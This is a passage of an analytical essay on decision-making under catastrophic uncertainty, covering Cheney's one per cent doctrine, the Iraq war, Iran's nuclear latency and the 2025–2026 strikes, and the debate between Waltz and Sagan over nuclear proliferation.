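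Uncertainty can also strengthen the case for early action. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose argument Phillips-Robins discusses, made this case about climate change. Scientists thought there was about a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, as people's heights do, there is little chance of more than six degrees. But some quantities, such as the death tolls of wars and pandemics, have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If warming is like that, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 per cent. Most of the expected harm could then come from outcomes that a typical forecast leaves out.

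Weitzman's calculation makes the expected loss infinite if the tail is fat enough and some standard economic assumptions hold, which implies that a society should spend almost everything it has to avoid the danger. Phillips-Robins rejects that conclusion because even extinction is a finite loss. But any limit an analyst sets on the loss is partly arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on that limit. Phillips-Robins recommends that governments calculate costs and benefits anyway, then ask for a convincing explanation in words of how the disaster would happen and how the policy would prevent it.

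This is a useful check on estimates like Cheney's. "One per cent" often means only that an official cannot rule something out, and nobody can reliably tell a one in 100 chance from a one in 10,000 chance of an event that has never happened. For an attack that would kill a million people, the first chance implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second implies 100. City Journal objects to Sunstein's approach for this reason, arguing that leaders cannot know the real risks in some of the cases where they most need guidance. Phillips-Robins replies that leaders still have to choose, and that doing nothing also implies a judgement about how likely the disaster is.

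Often the exact probability does not change the right decision. Questioning the Pakistani scientists was worthwhile at either figure, and invading Pakistan to secure its nuclear weapons would have been reckless at either.

### When the response is dangerous too

Attacking a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. If a government removed a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe by launching an attack that had a 2 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, it would double the danger. The doctrine cannot guide this choice, because it treats any chance of disaster of at least 1 per cent as a certainty, and both attacking and waiting carry such a chance.

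Sunstein argues, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a government would be paralysed if it followed the doctrine everywhere and refused to do anything that had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Even inaction might be ruled out, because it could carry the same risk. One of his examples, according to City Journal, is closing America's borders in case a cargo ship is carrying a nuclear bomb. The loss of trade could make the world poorer and kill thousands of people as a result.

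Phillips-Robins finds the same difficulty in biology and computing. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might cause it, and artificial intelligence could cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. A rule of always avoiding the worst outcome therefore can't settle whether to allow such work or ban it.

Stern and Wiener recommend comparing all the risks that a policy would reduce with all those it would increase. They observe that the political left tends to favour precaution against pollution and oppose it in war, while the right does the reverse. They want both sides to judge each policy by its likely consequences instead.

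Anyone making such a comparison must also decide whose deaths to count. Waldron criticises Sunstein for paying too little attention to justice, particularly for defending an analysis of American climate policy that considered only costs and benefits to Americans. A preventive war raises the same problem. If a government counts only its own citizens, a war that protects a few thousand of them can look worthwhile even if it kills 50,000 foreigners.

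### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the nuclear judgment. The agencies were less alarmed about the intent of Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that Saddam seemed for the moment to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become much less restrained if he decided that an American attack was inevitable.

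If the agencies were right, an invasion was the event most likely to make Saddam use his weapons. Officials who were certain he had them therefore had more reason to fear invading than those who doubted it. Supporters of the war could answer that he would be harder to fight once he had a nuclear bomb.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the American search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stockpile that year, apart from some old shells that turned up later. It seemed to have given up its biological programme by 1996. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, though Duelfer found no written plan for this. Saddam had left other governments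 in doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

So the agencies had been roughly right that Saddam wanted such weapons but wrong that he had them, although capability is supposed to be easier to judge than intent. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. The CIA had also decided that aluminium tubes bought for rockets were for enriching uranium. Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, analysts tended to read gaps in the evidence as more concealment.

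The commission found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. It had no authority to examine how the administration used the intelligence, so its report cannot show whether the one percent doctrine affected the decision.

Better intelligence would not have helped a government that really followed the doctrine. If analysts had put the chance that Iraq had these weapons at 5 per cent instead of treating it as nearly certain, the case for war would have been much weaker by any ordinary calculation, but the chance would still have been above the doctrine's 1 per cent threshold.

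Even if Iraq had biological weapons, a catastrophe was not necessarily likely. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that Iraq had them, a 5 per cent chance that Saddam would use them without provocation or give them to terrorists, and a 10 per cent chance that the resulting attack would kill a million people. The chance of that catastrophe would be 0.45 per cent, which is below Cheney's 1 per cent threshold. These numbers are invented, but anyone who argued for action only because Saddam probably had the weapons was ignoring his intentions and the difficulty of a successful attack.

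The doctrine may not have been the real reason for the war. Officials told the public they were sure the weapons existed, which suggests they did not expect a 1 per cent chance to persuade anyone. Waldron thinks some of them were lying and wanted to make an example of a defiant government. He thinks others sincerely believed the weapons might exist, and might have put the chance at one in three or one in five.

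Even at those odds, the government could have waited for more evidence. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding a stockpile. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said in early March that he needed months rather than years to finish. Someone who was at first 80 per cent sure that Iraq had the weapons, and who thought the inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding them by then if it had them, should have been only about 55 per cent sure after they found none.

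The American and British governments instead argued that Iraq had to prove it had no such weapons. Stern and Wiener compare this with environmental rules that require a company to show its product is safe. A company can test a product, but it is much harder for a country to prove that nothing is hidden in its territory. Finding no weapons did little to reassure people who already believed Iraq had them, as with Team B and the Soviet submarine detectors.

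There were reasonable arguments against waiting. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. Saddam had also let the inspectors back only under the threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep an army on his border indefinitely. But these arguments concern how reliable the inspectors were and the drawbacks of waiting another few months, and a government could have weighed both against the harm and expense of a war.

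By 2008, Waldron wrote, those costs included the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, and the war had left the United States unable to use force against similar threats elsewhere. Stigler considers the invasion the primary cause of the rise of several terrorist groups, including the Islamic State. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons share responsibility for the war, but they did not decide to invade before the inspectors had finished. That decision was about how much doubt to accept, and it would have been a poor one even if Iraq had turned out to have some of the weapons.

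Stern and Wiener point out that when an American agency wants to impose a costly safety rule, a White House office reviews its estimate of the costs and benefits. They find no comparable system for counter-terrorism, and propose that a similar office review such measures, including wars, before the government acts. The office would still work for the president, so it might struggle to stop a war he had already decided to fight. But its review would at least force officials to write down how likely they thought the danger was and how many people they expected the war to kill.

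## Is the ability to build a nuclear weapon already a threat?

In 2003 Iraq had no nuclear weapon and no programme that could soon have made one. Some other states could build a bomb but have not. Analysts call this ability nuclear latency. Brazil, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Iran have all enriched uranium, which is the hardest step in making a uranium bomb, but only Iran's enrichment has led to a war.

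Singer's equation underestimates the threat from a latent state that could finish a nuclear bomb in six months, because it gives the state no nuclear capability, and so no nuclear threat, until the bomb is finished. A better estimate multiplies three chances: that the government decides to build a bomb, that it succeeds before anyone stops it, and that somebody then uses the weapon. If those chances are 10, 50 and 2 per cent, the overall chance is one in 1,000. Inspections and air strikes are both meant to lower the chance that the government succeeds, but an air strike may also raise the chance that it decides to build a bomb.

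### From uranium to a bomb

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges enrich uranium by gradually removing the other atoms. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* explains that most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. These percentages understate how close enriched uranium is to weapons grade, because most of the other atoms are removed while the percentage is still low.

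| Uranium-235 | Other atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | about 140 | none |
| 5% | 19 | about 70% |
| 60% | 0.7 | about 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | all |

The last column uses the standard formula for separation work and assumes a typical amount of waste. A country that stocks reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the separation work needed for a bomb, and one that stocks uranium enriched to 60 per cent has done nearly all of it. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb.

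Iran would then still have had to build the bomb. Engineers have to turn uranium gas into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and add a device that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. A crude bomb that fits in a lorry is easier to make than a warhead that can survive a missile flight. At the time, American agencies thought the whole job would take Iran three to six months.

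Estimates of how long a country would need to build a nuclear weapon start from the day its government decides to build one. If an agency says a country is six months from a bomb, and says the same a year later, the country may not have started.

### Why inspectors count uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They may still enrich uranium. Under arrangements known as safeguards, each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras to check that none has gone missing.

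The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as its measure of the material needed for one bomb. Inspectors should check a material more often if it can be turned into a weapon more quickly. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

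Inspectors count material because they can measure it, and because a kilogram of uranium is the same in every country. If uranium goes missing, they raise the alarm whatever the reason. An inspector who tried to judge motives would have to tell some governments that they were less trustworthy than others, and those governments would probably stop cooperating. The next election or coup could also make the judgement out of date.

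When inspectors find every container of nuclear material in place, they know only that nobody has taken the material yet. They can also miss sites that a state never declared, as they did in Iraq before 1991. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Japan and Iran

Japan has far more bomb material than Iran by the IAEA's measure. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium from its power stations. Most of this is in Britain and France, but the 8 or 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for more than a thousand bombs. Weapons designers can use plutonium from power stations, though it is harder to work with. Japan also enriches uranium and builds large solid-fuel rockets.

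Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025. This stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs.

Washington worries about Iran's ten potential bombs and not Japan's thousand partly because Japan is an ally, as Wendt would expect. China is not Japan's ally, and it regularly complains about Japan's plutonium. The two countries' records are a better reason for Washington to treat them differently. Inspectors have had wide access in Japan for decades and have found no sign of weapons work. Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002 and a second one, at Fordow, until 2009. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that, until 2003, Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb. The agency also describes Iran as the only country without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog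 calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Iran's one nuclear power station does not need fuel enriched to that level.

Iran replies that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment. Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 per cent in a 2015 agreement with six powers, and exceeded that limit only after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

Japan's restraint is a policy that could change. In the late 1960s, Japanese officials commissioned a secret study of whether to build a bomb. It found that Japan could make one but would lose more than it gained, in part because it could rely on American protection. If that protection came to look doubtful, Japan would have less reason for restraint, but an assessor who tracked only its plutonium would miss the change.

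### Attacking before there is a bomb

The usual argument for a preventive attack is that a state still building its first bomb cannot retaliate with a nuclear weapon. Once it has a few bombs, the attacker could lose a city, and the bombs are easier to hide than the factories that made them. A government that is going to attack therefore has a strong reason to do so early, when it knows least about whether the other state will ever build a bomb.

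In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China to stop it from building a nuclear weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who studied the declassified records, describe plans for air raids and for sabotage by Taiwanese agents. Mao Zedong had said that China could survive a nuclear war. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to have his envoy ask Khrushchev in July 1963 whether the Soviet Union would help prevent one, but Khrushchev was not interested.

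Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking. He expected China to have few weapons for a long time and to use them cautiously, because it would fear American retaliation. An attack might only delay the programme, and the Americans could not be sure they knew where all the plants were. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb on 16 October.

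The planner was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts had thought China was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year, and they expected it to use plutonium. China tested before then and used enriched uranium. The planner's forecast that China would be cautious has also held for 62 years, but one country's restraint cannot show how the next country to build a bomb will behave.

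On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. That would have been difficult with French engineers and IAEA inspectors on the site.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources that before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a clear decision or enough money. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a uranium enrichment programme hidden from inspectors and released a leading physicist from detention to run it. The programme employed thousands of people by 1991, when the Gulf War stopped it.

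Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how a bomb would help him fight Israel. The raid seems to have turned that wish into an organised programme. It may also have delayed Iraq, since it destroyed the reactor and learning to enrich uranium took years.

A second Israeli raid, in 2007, was more successful. It destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, and nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another. However, the civil war that began in 2011 left Syria little chance to try.

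### Iran before the bombing

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the US Senate that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing a bomb more openly.

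Israel disagreed and began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. Trump said publicly that Gabbard was wrong. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

Both sides could cite the same stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as evidence, because a government would want it whether it had decided to build a bomb or wanted only to be close to one, to deter its enemies or get better terms in negotiations. Gabbard's agencies said they had seen no order to build a bomb, but Israel thought it might be too late by the time anyone saw one.

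Khamenei had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, which Iranian diplomats cited for two decades and American officials dismissed. According to Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, the ruling was always political as well as religious, because it let Iran run an advanced nuclear programme while insisting that it would not build a weapon.

### What the strikes changed

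On 2 July 2025 Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the bombing had set Iran's programme back by one to two years, citing intelligence assessments inside the Defense Department. Three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in May 2026 gave figures that imply a shorter delay, as reported in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) and, in more detail, in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. They said intelligence agencies had thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months, and after the strikes raised that estimate to between nine months and a year.

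The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei that day. Trump gave Iran's nuclear programme as one of his main reasons for the war. Two months later, the estimated time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon was still nine months to a year, partly because American forces had mostly bombed other targets.

| Period | Time to a weapon, once Iran decides | Inspectors' access to the 60% uranium |
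|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 3–6 months | regular |
| After the June 2025 strikes | 9–12 months | none |
| May 2026 | 9–12 months | none |

On these figures, the strikes delayed Iran by about six months, well short of the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years. They also led to the end of the inspections, which might have allowed other governments to learn when Iran had started making a bomb. Inspectors checking monthly would probably have noticed missing uranium at least two months before Iran could finish a bomb. Iran would now need longer, but other governments depend on spies and satellites for warning, which might come late or not at all.

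Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but not to the bombed ones, according to IAEA (2025). By November 2026 they could visit only the power station at Bushehr. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. His inspectors had lost track of it nearly eighteen months earlier, so the figure of 440.9 kilograms is an old measurement. The agency believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and before the 2026 war it and Western governments thought most of the stock had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

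The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Even a small plant could enrich Iran's 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Based on outside estimates of their performance, about 170 of Iran's newer centrifuges could enrich enough of this uranium for one bomb in roughly a month.

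The estimates could also be too pessimistic. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector quoted by Ynet, thinks this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argues that damage to Iran's air defences has left it less able to protect its nuclear sites.

### What each government says

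American officials say publicly that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon and that the strikes "obliterated" its nuclear facilities, but they still treat the remaining uranium as a grave danger. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Congress in the spring of 2026 that the uranium could kill millions, and cited the "radical nature" of the Iranian government as a reason to think it would use a bomb. Ten bombs on large cities could kill millions, far fewer than Bostrom's threshold of more than a billion. A small new arsenal within missile range of Israel would also bring back the problem Schelling described, because each side would have reason to fear being struck first.

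Israel wants the enriched uranium removed from Iran and enrichment there to end. It says Iran secretly kept important parts of its old warhead programme after 2003, and some independent experts agree.

Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons. Its envoy to the IAEA blames the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of inspections (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested the requests for access were probably meant to find out how well American bombs had worked. According to news.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Grossi thinks inspections could resume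 step by step without waiting for a political settlement.

Claims from unnamed officials need more caution. In November 2026 CNN reported that American intelligence had seen Iran planning for a possible attack on Washington with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Schiciano reports in *Trump says Iran could pay major price* that officials disagreed about whether Iran could or would carry out such an attack, and that some described the planning as a way for Tehran to give itself options. Rubio said on the record that he saw no imminent threat. Iran's foreign minister compared the report to the propaganda that preceded the Iraq war.

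### Can an attack create the intent?

On 24 July 2026 the New York Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that American agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a nuclear weapon more than his father did. According to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), the agencies believe he wants a warhead for a long-range missile and sees less value in a crude bomb. He has never publicly called for a nuclear weapon. He has been in hiding since an air strike wounded him on the first day of the war, and much of the evidence about his views predates the war.

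Even if the son wanted a bomb before the war, his father had the final say then and had not ordered one. By killing the father, the attackers may have given the decision to a man who already disagreed with him. An attack can therefore change a state's intent without changing anyone's opinion. Evidence that the son wanted a bomb in 2025 would not show that Iran was planning to build one that year.

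Other Iranians do seem to have become more open to building a bomb. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the elder Khamenei, said on television in October 2025 that if he could go back to the 1990s he would support building one, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. Members of parliament introduced a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, said Iran had no choice but to consider leaving the treaty and to revise its defence doctrine because of the threats against the country and its nuclear programme, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*.

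So far this is only talk. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's National Security Council, said in November that it had made no decision to change nuclear doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Some of the talk may be a bargaining tactic, since the threat to leave the treaty is one of Iran's few remaining sources of leverage. Sözcü also warns that the state organises the rallies at which crowds demand a bomb, so the rallies are weak evidence of public opinion.

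Iran's intent may have been conditional all along. Kamal Kharrazi, another adviser to Ali Khamenei, said in May 2024 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. If he meant it, Iran had a plan that depended on its being attacked, and those who say it already had a plan and those who say the attacks created one are both partly right.

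Iran's handling of its equipment is weak evidence of whether it is building a bomb. American officials say it has moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site. A government secretly building a bomb would do that, but so would one that only wanted to protect its centrifuges. Keeping inspectors out is ambiguous for the same reason, and Iran's enemies made both kinds of secrecy much harder to interpret by bombing it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iran is building a bomb, and is 95 per cent sure that a state building one would refuse inspections. If only 10 per cent of states not building a bomb would refuse in peacetime, a refusal should raise the analyst's estimate from 30 per cent to about 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of such states would refuse in wartime, a refusal should raise it only to about 34 per cent.

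Dated records would be far more useful for establishing whether Iran already had a plan to build a weapon when it was attacked on 13 June 2025. If it did, there should be orders, budgets, purchases or warhead design work from before that date, and the same people would probably have continued the work afterwards. If the attacks created the intent, the orders and spending should begin later, and the attacks should appear in minutes of meetings as the reason. In 2018, Israeli agents stole an archive of earlier weapons records from a Tehran warehouse. It confirmed that Iran had worked on a warhead, but mostly before the end of 2003. Historians could settle much of the argument about Osirak only because Saddam's government fell and left its files behind.

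The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that, more than a year after the first strikes, American agencies had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons development. This counts a little against both explanations, because a state with a plan ready might have hurried to carry it out, and so might one that had just learned it needed a bomb. But Iran may be working in secret, or it may be waiting until aircraft are no longer overhead. In November 2026 Gulf News still found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb.

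A government considering an attack cannot wait for the archives to show whether attacks make a state more likely to build a bomb, but it can work out how much that matters. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb over the next ten years, and that nobody would stop it. If an attack raises that chance to 25 per cent, the attackers have to defeat one later attempt in five to bring the risk of a bomb back to 20 per cent. If it raises the chance to 50 per cent, they have to defeat three in five, which probably means bombing the country again every few years.

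More bombing of Iran is a real possibility. In early December 2026 Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran, and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278* reports that Gadi Eisenkot, who expects to lead that government, has opposed attacking soon. Iran refuses to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the American blockade of its ports end. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters in May that Iran's uranium is probably in deep tunnels that American bombs cannot reach. If he is right, another air campaign would give Iran one more reason to want a bomb but would not destroy its uranium, which is enough to make ten.

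## What does the nuclear record show, and how far does it carry to other technologies?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Iran would be the tenth if it built a bomb. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25.

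Six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, after India's first test. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

Few people in 1945 would have predicted such a good result. Its implications for other dangerous technologies depend on how much good policy, the physics of uranium and luck each contributed to it.

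### Why Kennedy's forecast was too high

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he said the spread would happen "unless we are successful". That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A warning can turn out false because people acted on it, but this treaty probably did little to prevent the spread, since it allowed underground tests and neither France nor China signed it.

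As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five had weapons by then. If "capacity" meant the ability to build a bomb, his prediction was more accurate, because countries such as Sweden, Canada and West Germany could probably have built one within several years. Most of them decided not to, so a forecast of the number of nuclear states based on capability alone would have been too high.

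Alliances help explain those decisions. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and when South Korea and Taiwan began weapons work in the 1970s, Washington threatened to withdraw its support unless they stopped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave governments some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either. A few states gave weapons up. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

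The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself is hard to judge, because a government that did not want a bomb lost little by signing. Iraq and Libya signed and then ran secret weapons programmes. The arrangements have also weakened. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members ended their review conference that May without an agreed document, for the third time running. If American protection has discouraged allies from building nuclear weapons, doubts about it could lead some of them to do so.

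### Why has nobody used one?

Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, agrees with the usual view that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war hard to imagine. But he adds that a leader might use a few nuclear weapons to avoid a devastating defeat, believing the enemy would be too frightened to respond.

Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why nuclear powers have held back against countries that have no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent could have answered a nuclear attack in kind. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991 and argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not use. Some of her best evidence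 comes from officials who disliked the taboo. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said in 1953 that the government had to find some way of removing it.

American generals also had practical reasons for restraint. Guerrillas in a jungle make poor targets, and a study that Colin Powell requested in 1991 showed that destroying one dispersed Iraqi division would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. The taboo may be weak among the public, too. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. The respondents did not have to give the order, so their answers are weaker evidence of how a president would act.

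The war in Ukraine could have provided a harder test. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian troops never got that far, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. Putin may have held back since then because he feared NATO, worried about China's reaction or lacked useful targets.

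Public promises are weak evidence of a taboo. On 19 November 2026 Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The three leaders promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits on their arsenals.

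Bostrom's explanation, luck, is compatible with the others, since a safeguard that stops 99 mistakes in 100 still lets one through, and avoiding disaster then depends on luck. The false alarms and the confusion aboard the Soviet submarine off Cuba suggest that luck mattered at least sometimes.

These explanations apply to other technologies to different degrees. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A taboo can restrain nine governments that care about their reputations, but it would do little to stop the one person in a million who wants to break it. If the nuclear record is due to luck, that luck may not continue.

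### Would more nuclear states make war less likely?

Kenneth Waltz, an American realist political scientist, thought Kennedy had worried about the wrong thing. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he observed that the number of nuclear-armed states had grown to only seven in 35 years, and he did not expect the pace to change much. He was right about the pace, as the net increase since then has been two.

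Waltz welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that states start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that no gain is worth losing their cities. He also argued that even a small arsenal can deter, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every bomb. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest, he thought weak states would be especially careful, and later wrote that Iraq would be more cautious with nuclear weapons than without them. If deterrence failed, he expected the two sides to fire a few warheads and then stop.

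Scott Sagan, whose study of American nuclear accidents is discussed above, argues against Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. They disagree mainly about who controls the bomb. Waltz treats each state as if it had a single mind. Sagan replies that the weapons are in the hands of military organisations with their own routines, rivalries and interests. Pessimists of this kind fear that Indian or Pakistani officers will favour attacking early, leave weapons exposed or cause an accident, whatever their statesmen want. Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* explains that these pessimists do not claim the statesmen are irrational.

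South Asia has given both men some support. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian Kashmir and began a war that killed roughly a thousand soldiers or more. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI thinks probably have nuclear roles. Waltz's theory makes such fighting between nuclear states unlikely, but both times the two countries stopped before it grew much larger, as he would have expected.

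Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is a little too hard on Waltz, since a fair comparison must also count the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the great powers would fight one war per century that killed 70 million people, about as many as the Second World War, for an average of 700,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill a billion. Even if nuclear weapons prevented all of the conventional wars, they would save lives on average only if the annual chance of nuclear war stayed below 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,400.

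Rauchhaus, in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), used statistics on past wars to compare pairs of states. He found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and that war was far less likely when both did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran his analysis with his data and code, and reported in 2013 that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), notes that earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. When Bell and Miller used methods they considered more suitable, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

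There are too few cases to settle whether nuclear weapons prevent war between states that have them. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, which have existed for about 1,600 years between them, counting each pair from the year its second member got the bomb. If an ordinary pair of states had a one in 5,000 chance of going to war in any year, and nuclear weapons had no effect, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of no war in those 1,600 years. Many of the pairs also have little to fight about. Britain and Israel would probably be at peace without nuclear weapons, and Bell and Miller point out that many other pairs are restrained by distance and by how damaging a conventional war would be.

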